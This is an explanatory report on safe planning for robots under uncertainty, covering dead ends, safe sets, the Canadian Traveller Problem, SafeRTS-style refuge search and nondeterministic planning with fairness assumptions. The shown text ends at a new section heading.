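# Safe planning under uncertain hazards and unpredictable people

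## Hazards, dead ends and what a safety guarantee says

Safe planning is the part of automated planning and control theory that deals with machines whose actions can cause harm. A delivery robot in a hospital, a drone inspecting a factory or a self-driving car can hurt someone or wreck itself on the way to its destination. The problem is hard because the machine seldom has complete information about where the dangers are, and the people around it may do things its designers did not foresee. Researchers have developed methods ranging from graph search to statistical bounds on prediction error, and many come with a mathematical guarantee. Understanding such a guarantee requires knowing a few terms, which different research communities use in conflicting ways.

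### States, actions and policies

A *state* describes everything about the situation that matters to the problem. For a drone, the state is its location, height and battery level. The *agent* is the machine that chooses the *actions*, which change the state. The *goal* is a set of states, and the agent has to reach one of them.

Textbook search algorithms such as A* work on a map of states joined by actions. A* repeatedly extends the route with the smallest sum of cost so far and estimated cost remaining. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first complete route that A* selects has the lowest possible cost. The output is a fixed list of actions, such as left, left, forward. This list works if the map is complete and correct, every action has exactly the effect the map shows, and nobody else acts. If any of these assumptions fails, the robot may end up partway through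 the list in a state it does not cover.

A *policy* solves this problem by specifying an action for each situation or history, so it still applies when things turn out differently. The standard setting for policies is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action leads to next states with known probabilities and the agent can see which state it has reached. In *A Survey on Probabilistic Planning and Temporal Scheduling with Safety Guarantees*, Vermaelen, Dinh and Holvoet give the example of a drone whose "lift" action raises it one level with probability 0.8 and leaves it in place with probability 0.2.

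In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent no longer sees the state. It receives only noisy observations, as the drone does in poor light or with a weak GPS signal. So it keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and revises that belief by Bayes' rule after every action $a$ and observation $o$:

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)$$

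Here $T$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$, and $O$ is the probability of the observation after reaching $s'$. The *belief support* is the set of states with a belief above zero, which are the states the agent cannot rule out. It does not include their probabilities.

Neither model guarantees safety by itself. An optimal policy maximises expected reward, and designers often try to make it safe by attaching a large penalty to bad states. Vermaelen and colleagues explain that with a very high penalty the drone may make no progress, and with a lower one the planner can switch from too cautious to too reckless. A safety guarantee requires a separate specification of which states are bad and in what way.

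### Hazards, dead ends and losing states

A *hazard* is a state that counts as harm in itself, such as a robot at the bottom of a pit or a car in contact with a pedestrian. The designer decides which states count. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety filters for control engineers, lists mission failure among the unacceptable losses, along with injury, property damage and pollution.

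Mission failure is better treated separately from harm, because it has its own exact definition. A *dead end* is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) writes $P^*(s)$ for the highest probability of ever reaching the goal from $s$ under any policy, and calls $s$ a dead end when $P^*(s) = 0$. A dead end need not involve harm, so a robot locked in a room is in one if its goal lies outside, even if the robot is undamaged. The paper's own examples include a traveller who misses a connecting flight, and so misses a concert and loses the price of the ticket, and a party climbing Everest, for whom the dead end is a fatal accident.

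The *safe set* contains the states from which the agent can avoid every hazard forever, whatever the modelled environment does. More precisely, it is the largest set that contains no hazard and in which every state has at least one action that keeps the agent inside the set under every outcome the model allows. Control theorists call it the maximal safe set or viability kernel. The section on shields covers how to compute it.

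Any state outside the safe set is a *losing state*. Hazards are losing states trivially. The ones that cause trouble are those in which nothing has happened yet. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, gives the cleanest case, a robot moving along a line towards a wall. At speed $v$ and with a maximum deceleration of $\bar{u}$, it needs a distance of

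$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\bar{u}}$$

to stop, so every state closer to the wall than that is losing. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) has a car doing 80 km/h, which cannot avoid the curb from one metre away and has plenty of options from one kilometre. The formula locates the boundary between those extremes. If the brakes manage 8 metres per second squared and there is no room to swerve, it lies at about 31 metres. On a wet road that halves the deceleration it lies at about 62, so a car 50 metres out is in the safe set on a dry day and in a losing state on a wet one.

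A car can reach a dead end even at low speed. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a car on a slope with an engine too weak to climb back up. The car has not crashed yet, but no sequence of controls can prevent a crash.

Dead ends and losing states cut across each other, as a few small cases show.

| Case | Hazard? | Dead end? | Losing state? |
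|---|---|---|---|
| Robot locked in an empty room, goal outside | no | yes | no |
| Car one metre from a wall at 80 km/h, goal in the next town | no | yes, if the crash ends the trip | yes |
| The same car, with its finish line half a metre ahead | no | no | yes |
| Robot touching someone's ankle, able to drive on to its goal | yes | no | yes |
| Robot in a pit that it cannot climb out of | yes | yes | yes |

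The third row shows why a high probability of reaching the goal is no substitute for a safety guarantee. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) has a counterpart to the first row in its toy spaceship example. In one state, the ship can avoid crashing forever but can never get back to the other safe states.

Checking the next few moves for collisions is not enough, because a plan can be free of collisions as far as the planner looks and still end in a losing state, such as moving at high speed just short of an obstacle. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes a limit on the number of steps between entering such a state and suffering the harm, so a planner that looks far enough ahead can avoid both. Without that limit, the harm could come later than any fixed look-ahead would detect.

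The original papers use terms differently, which matters when comparing their theorems. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), a "dead-end" is a patient's state from which death is unavoidable whatever the treatment, which is a losing state in this report's terms. Vermaelen and colleagues use the same word for states with no recovery, such as a fatal crash. Eisele and colleagues call any state that is not a failure "safe", so their doomed car on the slope is safe but not "viable".

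The safe set also depends on the model. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), it consists of the states from which some policy avoids failure against every disturbance within a fixed bound. A wider bound can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. If the noise is unbounded, it may be impossible to guarantee safety for all time. In this case, Eisele and colleagues settle for a high probability of avoiding failure over a finite number of steps.

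### Three sources of uncertainty

The agent may not know where the hazards are, what its own actions will do, or what other people will do. These uncertainties need different remedies.

A robot can reduce its uncertainty about a fixed hazard, such as a pit, by taking time to observe it. Observation helps much less with a wheel that slips on one turn in fifty. The robot can measure the slip rate more precisely, but the next slip is still a matter of chance, so the plan needs a safety margin or a policy that recovers from slips. People are harder to plan for than either hazard because they have their own purposes, no specification gives the probabilities of their actions, and they may change their behavior in response to the robot.

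In Stanford HAI's 2022 interview *Designing Decision-Making Algorithms in an Uncertain World*, the aeronautics researcher Mykel Kochenderfer lists four sources of uncertainty: the state of the environment, the effects of one's own actions, how others will respond, and the model itself. The fourth differs from the rest because it is doubt about whether the model describes the other three correctly, and it appears below as doubt about premises. Real situations often combine these sources. For example, when a parked van blocks a car's view, the car's planner has to allow for uncertainty about whether a pedestrian is behind the van and about what that person will do next.

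A designer can describe each kind of uncertainty as a set of possibilities, with or without probabilities. According to LaValle's textbook chapter *Sequential Decision Theory*, the task without probabilities is to find a plan that works whatever nature does, while the task with them is to find the plan that does best on average. Safety guarantees can be classified the same way.

### The form of a guarantee

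Every guarantee discussed in the following sections has the form: *if these premises hold, harm has at most this chance*. A worst-case guarantee promises no harm under any behaviour the model allows. A probabilistic guarantee promises that the chance of harm stays below some number $\delta$, over a stated period, under stated assumptions. (The period matters: one in a thousand per trip and one in a thousand per year are very different promises.)

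*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) explains that a proof establishes a property of a model. It establishes a fact about a particular machine in a particular place only when combined with assumptions that link the model to that machine. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) includes the same dependence in its definition of a guaranteed safe system, where a verifier certifies that the system meets a safety specification *relative to* a world model.

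A safety proof cannot justify more confidence than we have in its premises. Suppose the proof limits the chance of harm to $\delta$ when its premises hold, the premises fail with probability $\eta$, and nothing is known about what happens when they fail. The chance of harm is then at most $\delta + \eta$. If $\delta$ is one in a million and $\eta$ is one in a thousand, this bound is about one in a thousand, and reducing $\delta$ further would barely lower it.

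The usual premises are these.

1. The hazard list is right. A theorem about avoiding collisions offers nothing to a person whom the robot scalds with coffee. *Safety with Agency* (2025), on driver assistance in motor racing, counts the list among the declared operating conditions and likens those conditions to a social contract between the operator, the public and policymakers.

2. The dynamics are right. The wet road above breaks this premise. So does a drone whose designers estimated that 0.8 from too few flights.

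3. The sensing is sound. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, describes the characteristic breakdown: the system keeps running and acting with full confidence, on the basis of a state that is not the real one. Nothing in the plan looks wrong, because relative to the false state nothing is wrong.

4. Other people stay within the bounds assumed for them, whether a top walking speed or a resemblance to recorded behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues give a case where this could fail slowly. A million miles of safe driving supports a low failure rate, but if human drivers grow used to autonomous cars and start driving more aggressively around them, that record may no longer apply.

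5. The computation finishes in time. Derajić notes that standard grid-based methods for computing safe sets stop being practical at around five or six state variables, and that even small problems take seconds to minutes. A robot that keeps discovering new obstacles would strictly need a fresh solution after each one. Approximations are faster, and the guarantee then depends on the size of their errors.

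6. The start is safe. No method helps the car that is already one metre from the wall.

Good average accuracy does not establish the second and third premises, because a model can be right nearly everywhere and still be wrong at the edge of the pit. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, stresses that errors in observation, memory, dynamics or execution can each lead to an unsafe decision.

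Published papers state some of these premises far more often than others. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime monitoring that appeared between 2014 and 2024, and labelled each by type. Assumptions about the model made up 53.8% of the labels, while sensing and perception together made up 8.5%. Sensing and perception assumptions were scarce even where safety claims clearly depend on what the machine can measure. Explicit assumptions about human behaviour were rarer still, but this finding deserves less weight because the survey deliberately excluded research on human interaction. The survey also found that many safety results hold only within a declared region of starting states, though a careless reader could think they hold generally.

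### The fork

We can compare the methods with a small example. A robot stands at a fork. The short route to its goal takes 4 steps and crosses a cell that hides a pit with probability 0.1. The long route takes 10 steps and has no pit. The robot can inspect the suspect cell from the fork. Each reading counts as one step and is correct with probability 0.9, whether or not there is a pit, independently of the other readings.

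If the robot falls into the pit, it breaks and stays there, so the pit is both a hazard and a dead end. The map is complete except for whether the pit exists, which makes the problem a very small POMDP. The state is the robot's position and whether the pit exists. The initial belief gives the pit a probability of 0.1, so the belief support contains both possibilities. The short route saves six steps, minus one for each reading the robot takes.

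Most of the six premises are easy to grant here. The hazard list has one entry, moves never fail, nobody else is present, the computation is trivial, and the fork is in the safe set because the long route leads away from it. The guarantee depends mainly on the 0.1, the 0.9 and the assumption that the sensor's errors are independent. The 0.1 must have come from some source, perhaps a record of similar cells. If the sensor errs because of a smear on its lens, it may make the same mistake every time, and ten readings would then provide little more information than one.

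## Searching where the hazards are not on the map

The robot at the fork knows which cell may be hazardous, but a robot entering an unfamiliar warehouse has a map full of blanks, any of which could be open floor, a stack of crates or the top of a staircase. It could try to plan in advance for every possible map, but twenty cells that may each be free or blocked already allow about a million maps. In *Performance Bounds for Planning in Unknown Terrain*, Koenig, Smirnov and Tovey (2003) give this large number of contingencies as the reason such planning is typically intractable.

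In *online search*, the robot plans a route on its current map, follows it for a step or more, looks around, corrects the map and plans again. The widely used D* algorithm avoids redoing most of the earlier work by repairing only the parts of its previous search that the new information affects. *Fast Replanning for Navigation in Unknown Terrain* (Koenig and Likhachev, 2005) introduced D* Lite, a simpler algorithm that moves the robot in the same way.

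### Treating unseen cells as free

The planner has to assume something about unmapped cells, and it usually makes the *freespace assumption*, which treats a cell as free until the robot sees that it is blocked. If the planner treated all unmapped cells as blocked, a robot in a new building might never leave the doorway.

This optimism is harmless if the obstacles stay where they are, the robot sees each obstacle before running into it, and it can always go back the way it came. Under these conditions, the robot eventually reaches the goal or learns that it cannot. Each planned route ends either at the goal or with the discovery of an obstacle missing from the map, which can happen at most once per obstacle. If the corrected map contains no route, none exists in reality, because the map's only errors are cells that it wrongly shows as free.

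It may walk a long way first. *Sensor-Based Planning with the Freespace Assumption* (1997) showed that the method has good performance guarantees on some kinds of map, such as grids, but that other methods do better in the worst case in general.

### The Canadian Traveller Problem

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced the standard model of this problem in 1991. In the *Canadian Traveller Problem*, a traveller has a complete road map with distances and wants to get from $s$ to $t$. Snow has closed at most $k$ roads. The traveller finds out that a road is closed only on reaching one of its ends.

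The usual measure of a strategy is its *competitive ratio*, the distance the traveller covers divided by the length of the shortest open route, which someone who knew all the closures would take. With a ratio of 3, the traveller never goes more than three times as far as necessary.

Westphal proved in 2009 that no deterministic strategy can guarantee a ratio below $2k+1$. Suppose $k+1$ separate roads lead from $s$ to $t$, each a kilometre long, and snow can close each one only just before $t$. The traveller has to walk almost the whole kilometre to find a closure, and then walk back. An adversary can predict the order in which a deterministic strategy tries the roads, and close all but the last. The traveller then makes $k$ return trips of two kilometres each before reaching $t$ by the last road, which adds one more kilometre. With three closures, the traveller walks seven kilometres instead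 of one.

A simple strategy achieves this ratio on every map. Each time the traveller finds a road closed, they return to $s$ and take the shortest route not yet known to be closed. That route is never longer than the shortest open route, since the traveller's map still contains every open road. Each failed attempt, including the return to $s$, is therefore at most twice as long as the shortest open route. There are at most $k$ failed attempts, and the last attempt is no longer than the shortest open route.

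Randomness roughly halves the ratio. If the traveller tries the parallel roads in random order, the adversary cannot know which will come last, and the traveller makes $k/2$ failed trips on average. The expected ratio is $k+1$, and no randomised strategy can guarantee a better one on all maps. Bellitto, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian Traveller Problems in Temporal Graphs*, proved that finding the best strategy for a particular map is NP-hard with as few as four closures.

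Most robots replan greedily after each surprise, taking the shortest route on the corrected map from wherever they are instead of returning to the start. On general maps, the ratio of greedy replanning can grow exponentially with $k$. Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko (2026), in *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids*, constructed a case in which greedy replanning also does badly on a street grid.

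In their example, the goal lies three blocks east of the start. The traveller walks one block east and finds the streets ahead and to the south closed. It goes one block north to get round, finds the street east closed there as well, and goes north again. Suppose it is now $j$ blocks north of its original street. If the next street north turns out to be open, the remaining trip is $j+4$ blocks. Turning back and passing south of the closures would take $j+6$. Going north therefore always looks two blocks shorter, however often it has failed. After using up all $k$ closures, the traveller crosses and comes back down, having covered

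$$1 + (k-1) + 1 + (k-1) + 1 = 2(k-1)+3$$

blocks. The best route goes one block south, three east and one north, which makes 5. With $k=10$ the traveller covers 21 blocks, and each further closure adds two more.

The same paper gives a much better strategy for *solid* grids, which have streets of equal length and no holes larger than a single block. The strategy limits the distance the traveller may cover in each round of attempts, and doubles the limit when a round fails. This prevents the traveller from following one unlucky direction indefinitely. The strategy's competitive ratio is of order $\sqrt{k}$, and no deterministic strategy can achieve a lower order.

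A 10-by-10-block grid shows why the square root appears. The start is in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. Snow closes every north-south street except those on the left and right edges, which leaves eleven long east-west corridors, and it closes ten of these at their far end. That takes 100 closures. In the worst case the traveller tries the open corridor last and covers at least 200 blocks, when 20 would have been enough. The ratio is 10, the square root of 100, whereas the bound for general maps is 201. The grid limits the ratio because its streets cross so often that an adversary needs many closures to build even one long blind corridor. If the streets can have any length, or the grid has large holes, an adversary can create long detours with few closures, and no deterministic strategy can guarantee a ratio below $2k-1$.

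### What the bounds assume

These bounds depend on two premises: a route always remains, and the traveller can undo every mistake.

Chernyshev and colleagues define the problem so that the closures must leave $s$ and $t$ connected. A designer who knows $k$ can check this on the map. Bellitto and colleagues explain that the traveller is sure to have a route exactly when it would take at least $k+1$ closures to cut $s$ off from $t$. The fork has two separate routes, so it meets this condition for $k=1$ but not for $k=2$.

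The second premise, that the traveller can turn back, is easier to overlook because it is built into the two-way roads. Every calculation above includes a walk back. Bellitto and colleagues also study networks where connections exist only at certain times, as on a railway, and there a wrong move can be permanent. In a simple version of one of their examples, a traveller arrives at a station knowing that at most one train will be cancelled. The traveller could reach the goal by waiting there for the next train, or by leaving at once for a second station and catching a different train. If passengers hear of a cancellation only at departure time, neither choice is safe, because the cancelled train could be the one the traveller chose. With the same timetable, the traveller always gets through if the first station announces its cancellations when the traveller arrives, before the choice has to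 be made. The traveller waits if the first station's train is running, and otherwise leaves for the second station, where no further cancellation is possible.

A pit violates the second premise. The optimistic robot at the fork treats the suspect cell as free, takes the short route and falls in with probability 0.1. Replanning does not help, because no action leads out of the pit. If the robot could reliably see the pit from the neighbouring cell, the fork would be a Canadian Traveller Problem with $k=1$. The robot would walk at most two steps, see the pit, return and take the long route, taking at most 14 steps in total instead of 10.

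### Two worlds that look the same

Even a cleverer algorithm could not always avoid such traps. Russell and Norvig claim in their standard AI textbook that "no algorithm can avoid dead ends in all state spaces". Weinman quotes the line on the course page *Online Search* and asks students for a case from their own lives in which several different worlds looked identical.

The proof uses two such worlds. In both, a corridor leads to a junction. In world A the left turn goes over a cliff and the right turn leads to the goal, while in world B the turns are swapped. The agent observes the same things in both worlds before it turns, so a deterministic algorithm must turn the same way in both, and in one of them it goes over the cliff. A randomised algorithm that turns left with probability $p$ survives with probability $1-p$ in A and $p$ in B, so in at least one of them its chance of survival is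 at most 1/2. With ten such junctions in a row, its chance of surviving some arrangement of cliffs is at most about one in a thousand.

The argument still holds if the algorithm looks further ahead. In *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, Cserna, Doyle and colleagues (2018) consider an algorithm that has time to examine $k$ states before it must move. The adversary puts $k+1$ identical-looking states after the junction on each side, and places the goal beyond whichever side the algorithm does not choose.

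The theorem is about *all* state spaces, so an agent can do better if it knows something about the one it is in. A warning sign at the junction would let the agent distinguish A from B. A record showing that left turns are nearly always harmless would justify accepting a small risk, even though the agent still couldn't tell which of the two it was in. The theorem's limit also applies to an agent that learns by trying out its actions.

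One sufficient condition is that the state space is *safely explorable*, meaning that the agent can reach some goal from every state it could get into. Yousef's Notes' *Online Search Agents* contrasts such spaces with those containing cliffs or one-way streets. Mazes and sliding-tile puzzles are safely explorable because every move can be reversed. A space with one-way streets can also qualify if the driver can always find another route to the goal. Despite the name, the definition rules out only dead ends, not harm. A warehouse can be safely explorable even if a robot can run over someone's foot there and carry on to its goal.

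### Keeping an escape route

Most places where robots work are not safely explorable, so a planner needs some other source of knowledge about dead ends. SafeRTS, an algorithm that Cserna and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a *safety predicate*, a user-supplied rule that marks certain states from which the goal is likely to be reachable. They call these states "safe", but this report calls them *refuges* to avoid confusion with the safe set defined earlier. For a car on a racetrack, every state in which the car is standing still is a refuge. The predicate does not have to classify every state, and unmarked states are unknown.

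SafeRTS is designed for a planner that must choose its next action within a fixed time. It assumes that the agent can see its current state and that every action has exactly the predicted effect, so nothing is missing from the model. It guards against dangers just beyond the edge of the search, where the planner has not had time to look. The adversary argument also applies to these dangers.

The usual approach, an algorithm called LSS-LRTA*, spends all of its time on the goal. It explores outward from the current state in the manner of A*, picks the most promising state on the edge of the explored region, and commits to the actions leading there. The agent may arrive at high speed one step from a wall. SafeRTS divides the time between progress and safety:

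1. It explores towards the goal as A* does, starting with a budget of ten states.
2. It takes the most promising state on the edge of the explored region and searches from there for a path to a refuge, with the same budget. An estimate of the number of steps to the nearest refuge guides this search. On the racetrack, the estimate is the larger of the car's two speed components, since the car can reduce each by one per step.
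3. If it finds a path, it has a *safety proof*. It marks every state on the path as having an escape, and resets the budget to ten. If it finds none, it doubles the budget and returns to exploring.
4. When time runs out, it extends the marks backwards to every explored state that leads to a marked one. It then looks for the most promising edge state whose route passes through a marked state, and moves the agent to the last marked state on that route.
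5. If there is no such state, the agent stays where it is, if it can, and the search continues.

A car at speed 4 on the racetrack needs four steps to stop, covering 3, 2, 1 and then 0 cells. If the car is travelling straight, the planner therefore lets it reach that speed only where it has found six free cells to stop in. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead has to keep the car slow.

Searching for refuges is more practical than searching for dead ends. A single path to a refuge proves that a state has an escape, whereas proving that it is a dead end requires ruling out every continuation. If the search budget runs out before either is proved, the state's safety remains unknown, and SafeRTS does not commit to it.

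Cserna and colleagues compared SafeRTS with LSS-LRTA* on two simulated problems: a set of three racetracks, and a grid of 50 by 50 cells full of moving obstacles, with scattered bunkers as refuges. LSS-LRTA* crashed in a substantial share of runs on both, and still crashed in some when it could examine 1,000 states before each action. SafeRTS reached the goal in every run. The deliberate search for refuges matters, because a simpler variant that only noted refuges the ordinary search happened to come across did better than LSS-LRTA* but was still unreliable.

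### The Airspace test

In *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search*, Cserna, Gall and Ruml (2019) built a test called Airspace in which speed and danger both increase with altitude. An aircraft has to cover a long distance, and in each step it moves forward by as many cells as its altitude. Altitudes 0 and 1 contain no obstacles and count as refuges. Above them, each cell holds an obstacle with probability 0.05. The probability of a collision when flying level at altitude $a$ for one step is therefore $1 - 0.95^a$, which is 14% at altitude 3 and 62% at altitude 19.

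They then measured, at each altitude, how many states have an escape and how hard it is to find.

| Altitude | Share of states with an escape | Average steps to a refuge | States examined per successful proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 9 | 10 |
| 11 | 0.64 | 16 | 21 |
| 15 | 0.35 | 25 | 45 |
| 19 | 0.06 | 32 | 68 |

About 94% of states at altitude 19 are dead ends. When an escape exists, finding it takes about seventeen times as much work as at altitude 3.

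The 2019 paper also changed when the search tries to prove states safe. SafeRTS alternates between exploring and proving, so it often proves a state safe and then explores along the same path, examining some states twice. The new framework, RTFS, finishes exploring first and then tries to prove that states at the edge of the explored region are safe. A proof from the edge is shorter and also covers all the states that lead there.

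In Airspace, all the planners avoided every dead end, so the test compared their speed. For this test, LSS-LRTA* was given a perfect dead-end detector, which no real planner has, as a benchmark for an agent that never has to spend time on safety. RTFS flew faster than SafeRTS and approached the benchmark as planning time increased, though more slowly when the airspace extended up to altitude 20. RTFS also drove faster on the racetrack, but SafeRTS often reached the goal sooner there, and the results in traffic were inconclusive.

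In an Airspace variant with fewer obstacles, the aircraft flew faster when RTFS spent 10% of its time on exploration and 90% on safety proofs than when it split the time evenly. This is because the aircraft gains the most speed at high altitudes, which need the longest proofs. The new split and a small change to the exploration method together doubled its speed. Cserna and colleagues caution that the best split depends on the problem.

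### What the guarantee needs

The 2018 paper proves that SafeRTS keeps the agent out of dead ends and eventually brings it to the goal. The proof requires a finite number of states, a cost estimate that is consistent and never too high, and action costs above some positive minimum. The most important premises for safety are that the agent starts in a refuge, can reach the goal from every refuge, and can wait in any of them, as a stopped car usually can but an aeroplane cannot.

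The proof is also for a more cautious version of SafeRTS than the one tested. The proved version ends every move in a refuge, while the tested version may end a move in any state with a known path to one. Cserna and colleagues used the latter because it seemed to perform slightly better. On the racetracks, this makes little difference to safety if the model is exact, since the car can always follow the path it has found. In the traffic problem, the guarantee applies to neither version, because some runs start outside a refuge and moving obstacles may trap an agent in its bunker for good. The perfect record there is experimental evidence and does not confirm the theorem.

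If a predicate marks too few states, the agent finds few escapes and makes little progress, but this does no harm. If it marks a state that it should not, the planner may steer towards a trap even though its proof looks valid. For example, a predicate that marks "standing still" as a refuge works well on an empty racetrack but is dangerous on a level crossing. The 2019 paper calls a predicate *strong* if the goal is reachable from every state it marks, and the guarantee requires a strong predicate. Small error rates also add up. If one refuge in a thousand is a dead end, and the errors are independent, an agent that passes through a thousand refuges has a 63% chance of entering at least one dead end.

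Even a strong predicate protects only against dangers that the model contains. Cserna and colleagues expect that their methods could extend to partly known environments, but they did not test them in any. If SafeRTS ran on a map that treats unseen cells as free, the escape path to the refuge could cross a pit. A designer can avoid this by using the optimistic map only to look for the goal, and requiring every escape path, along with the moves leading up to it, to stay on cells that the robot has confirmed to be free. The robot can then plan a route through the dark end of the warehouse as if it were open floor, but it has to be able to stop before it gets there.

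## Plans that must work in every case

An escape route keeps a robot out of dead ends while it explores, but it does not ensure that the robot reaches its goal. A stricter requirement is that the plan must reach the goal in every case the model allows. To check this, the planner doesn't need probabilities, only a list of the possible starting states and the possible outcomes of each action.

### Plans with and without sensing

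A *conformant* plan is a fixed list of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting state without any sensing. Suppose a robot is somewhere in a corridor of five cells and has to get to the right-hand end. Four moves to the right are enough, as long as the robot stays put when it pushes against the end wall. Its belief support, the set of cells it could be in, shrinks from {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} to {2, 3, 4, 5} after one move and to {5} after four. The robot is then certain to be at the goal, even though its starting cell is still unknown.

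A *contingent* plan branches on what the agent observes. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of a contingent planning problem: a set of facts that may be true or false, a description of the possible starting states, a goal, and two kinds of action. Ordinary actions require some facts to hold and change others, while sensing actions reveal facts without changing any.

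The junction with the hidden cliff has no conformant plan, because turning left is fatal in world A and turning right is fatal in world B. If there is a warning sign, the junction has a contingent plan: read the sign, then turn right in A and left in B.

A planner can find both kinds of plan by searching over belief supports instead of single states. This method is called AND-OR search because the agent needs only one action that works (OR), but that action must work for every observation that may follow (AND).

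1. If every state in the current set is a goal state, the set is solved.
2. Otherwise, the planner takes an action that is possible in every state of the set, and collects all the states it could lead to.
3. It splits these states into groups that would produce the same observation. Each group is a new belief support.
4. The action works if the planner can solve every group. The current set is solved if at least one action works.
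5. A set that already occurred earlier on the same branch counts as a failure, because the agent has made no progress.

At the junction, the search starts from {A, B}. Turning left or right fails because either resulting set includes the bottom of the cliff. Reading the sign produces two groups, {A} and {B}. Turning right solves {A} and turning left solves {B}, so reading the sign works. Without sensing, there is only ever one group, so any plan the search finds is conformant.

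### Actions that may fail

Uncertainty can also come from the actions themselves. In fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning, the agent always sees its state, but an action may have several outcomes. A *strong* policy reaches the goal whichever outcomes occur. A *weak* policy reaches it for at least one sequence of outcomes, so it may need a favorable outcome at every step.

The set of states that have a strong policy can be built up backwards from the goal states $G$:

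$$T_0 = G, \qquad T_{i+1} = T_i \cup \{\, s : \text{some action in } s \text{ has all its outcomes in } T_i \,\}$$

When a round adds no new states, the set is complete. In each state, the policy takes the action that got that state added. *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (Geffner and Geffner, 2018) introduces several test problems, including one with two islands. The agent can swim across and risk drowning, or take a longer route over a bridge after moving any animals that block it. No round adds the state in which the agent has drowned, so the backward construction never chooses swimming.

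It also rejects some actions that seem harmless. The drone whose "lift" action sometimes leaves it in place has no strong policy for gaining height, because the lift could fail every time. Yet if each lift succeeds with probability 0.8, the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in ten million.

A *strong cyclic* policy allows such retries. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a policy under which the goal stays reachable from every state the policy may lead to. The drone may repeat the loop many times, but it can still reach the goal by following the policy from any state it enters.

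### Fairness, and people who stand in the way

A strong cyclic policy is guaranteed to succeed only if the outcomes are *fair*, meaning that if the agent takes an action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome of that action occurs infinitely often. Rodriguez and colleagues show that strong and strong cyclic policies differ only in this assumption. A strong policy must succeed on every possible run, while a strong cyclic policy must succeed on every fair run.

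The usual justification for assuming fairness is that outcomes are random. If each outcome has some fixed probability above zero, the unfair runs together have probability zero. The policy then reaches the goal with probability 1, and the designer doesn't need to know the exact probabilities. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2020), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, confirm that fairness and chance are interchangeable when the task is to reach a goal, but not for more complicated tasks. For example, a robot might move from the middle room to the left or the right one, and always return to the middle. A run that alternates left and right is fair, because both outcomes keep occurring. But the robot never visits the left room twice in a row, and random outcomes would eventually produce this.

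Assuming fairness doesn't limit how long a plan can take either. If a gripper has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each attempt, a robot that keeps trying will succeed with probability 1, but it will need a thousand attempts on average.

A person who keeps stepping in the way can violate the assumption that repeated attempts will eventually succeed. Suppose a robot wants to pass someone in a doorway and tries the left side, then the right, then the left again. Its model lists two outcomes for each attempt, "clear" and "blocked". A wheel doesn't slip in response to earlier attempts, but a person can see which side the robot is heading for and move to the same side every time, out of misplaced politeness or for fun. "Clear" is then possible at every attempt but never happens. Records of other people in the same doorway would not show whether the robot will get through, because this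 person's choice depends on what the robot does.

The designer can drop the fairness assumption for people and require a strong policy. This treats everyone as an opponent, so finding a usable policy depends on limits to how people can move.

### Chance and an opponent in one problem

Many problems combine a machine whose actions are subject to chance with a person whose actions are not. Geffner and Geffner give a small example on a grid with three rows and two columns. The agent starts in the middle of the left column, facing an opponent in the middle of the right column, and must reach the right column. The agent can wait, cross to the opposite cell if that cell is empty, or try to move up or down. A vertical move takes it zero, one or two rows, at random. The opponent moves at most one row per turn.

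Their solution is for the agent to keep moving up and down until it is two rows away from the opponent, and then cross. If the two take turns, this works because an opponent who shadows the agent can close a gap of one row before the agent's next turn, but not a gap of two. An opponent who stays in the middle row does no better, since the agent can cross as soon as it starts a turn opposite an empty cell.

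Geffner and Geffner call this solution a *dual* policy. It relies on the agent's moves being fair but assumes nothing about the opponent's. The policy is not strong, because the agent's moves might fall short every time. "Strong cyclic" does not describe it properly either, because that guarantee would assume that the opponent's moves are fair too. Under that assumption, the agent could simply wait in the middle row until the opponent wandered off, but this plan would fail if the opponent never moved.

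Rodriguez and colleagues generalise the idea by letting the designer state each fairness assumption separately, along with the conditions under which it holds. For example, the designer can assume that a robot that keeps removing boxes from a doorway will eventually clear it, provided nobody keeps adding boxes forever.

Planning against an opponent is familiar from games. Chess programs use *minimax*, which rates each move by the opponent's best reply to it, each reply by the program's own best answer, and so on. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, apply the same calculation to hazards. Every hazard has the value 1, and every other state $s$ has the value

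$$V(s) = \min_{a} \; \max_{s'} \; V(s'),$$

where $a$ ranges over the agent's actions and $s'$ over the possible outcomes of $a$. Starting from 0 for every state that is not a hazard, a planner applies this formula until nothing changes. The states that still have the value 0 form the safe set.

A chess program usually has to stop looking ahead after some number of moves and estimate who is ahead, whereas a safety guarantee requires the exact answer. Endless play also counts differently, as a failure if the agent has to reach a goal and a success if it only has to avoid hazards.

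### The Wumpus board

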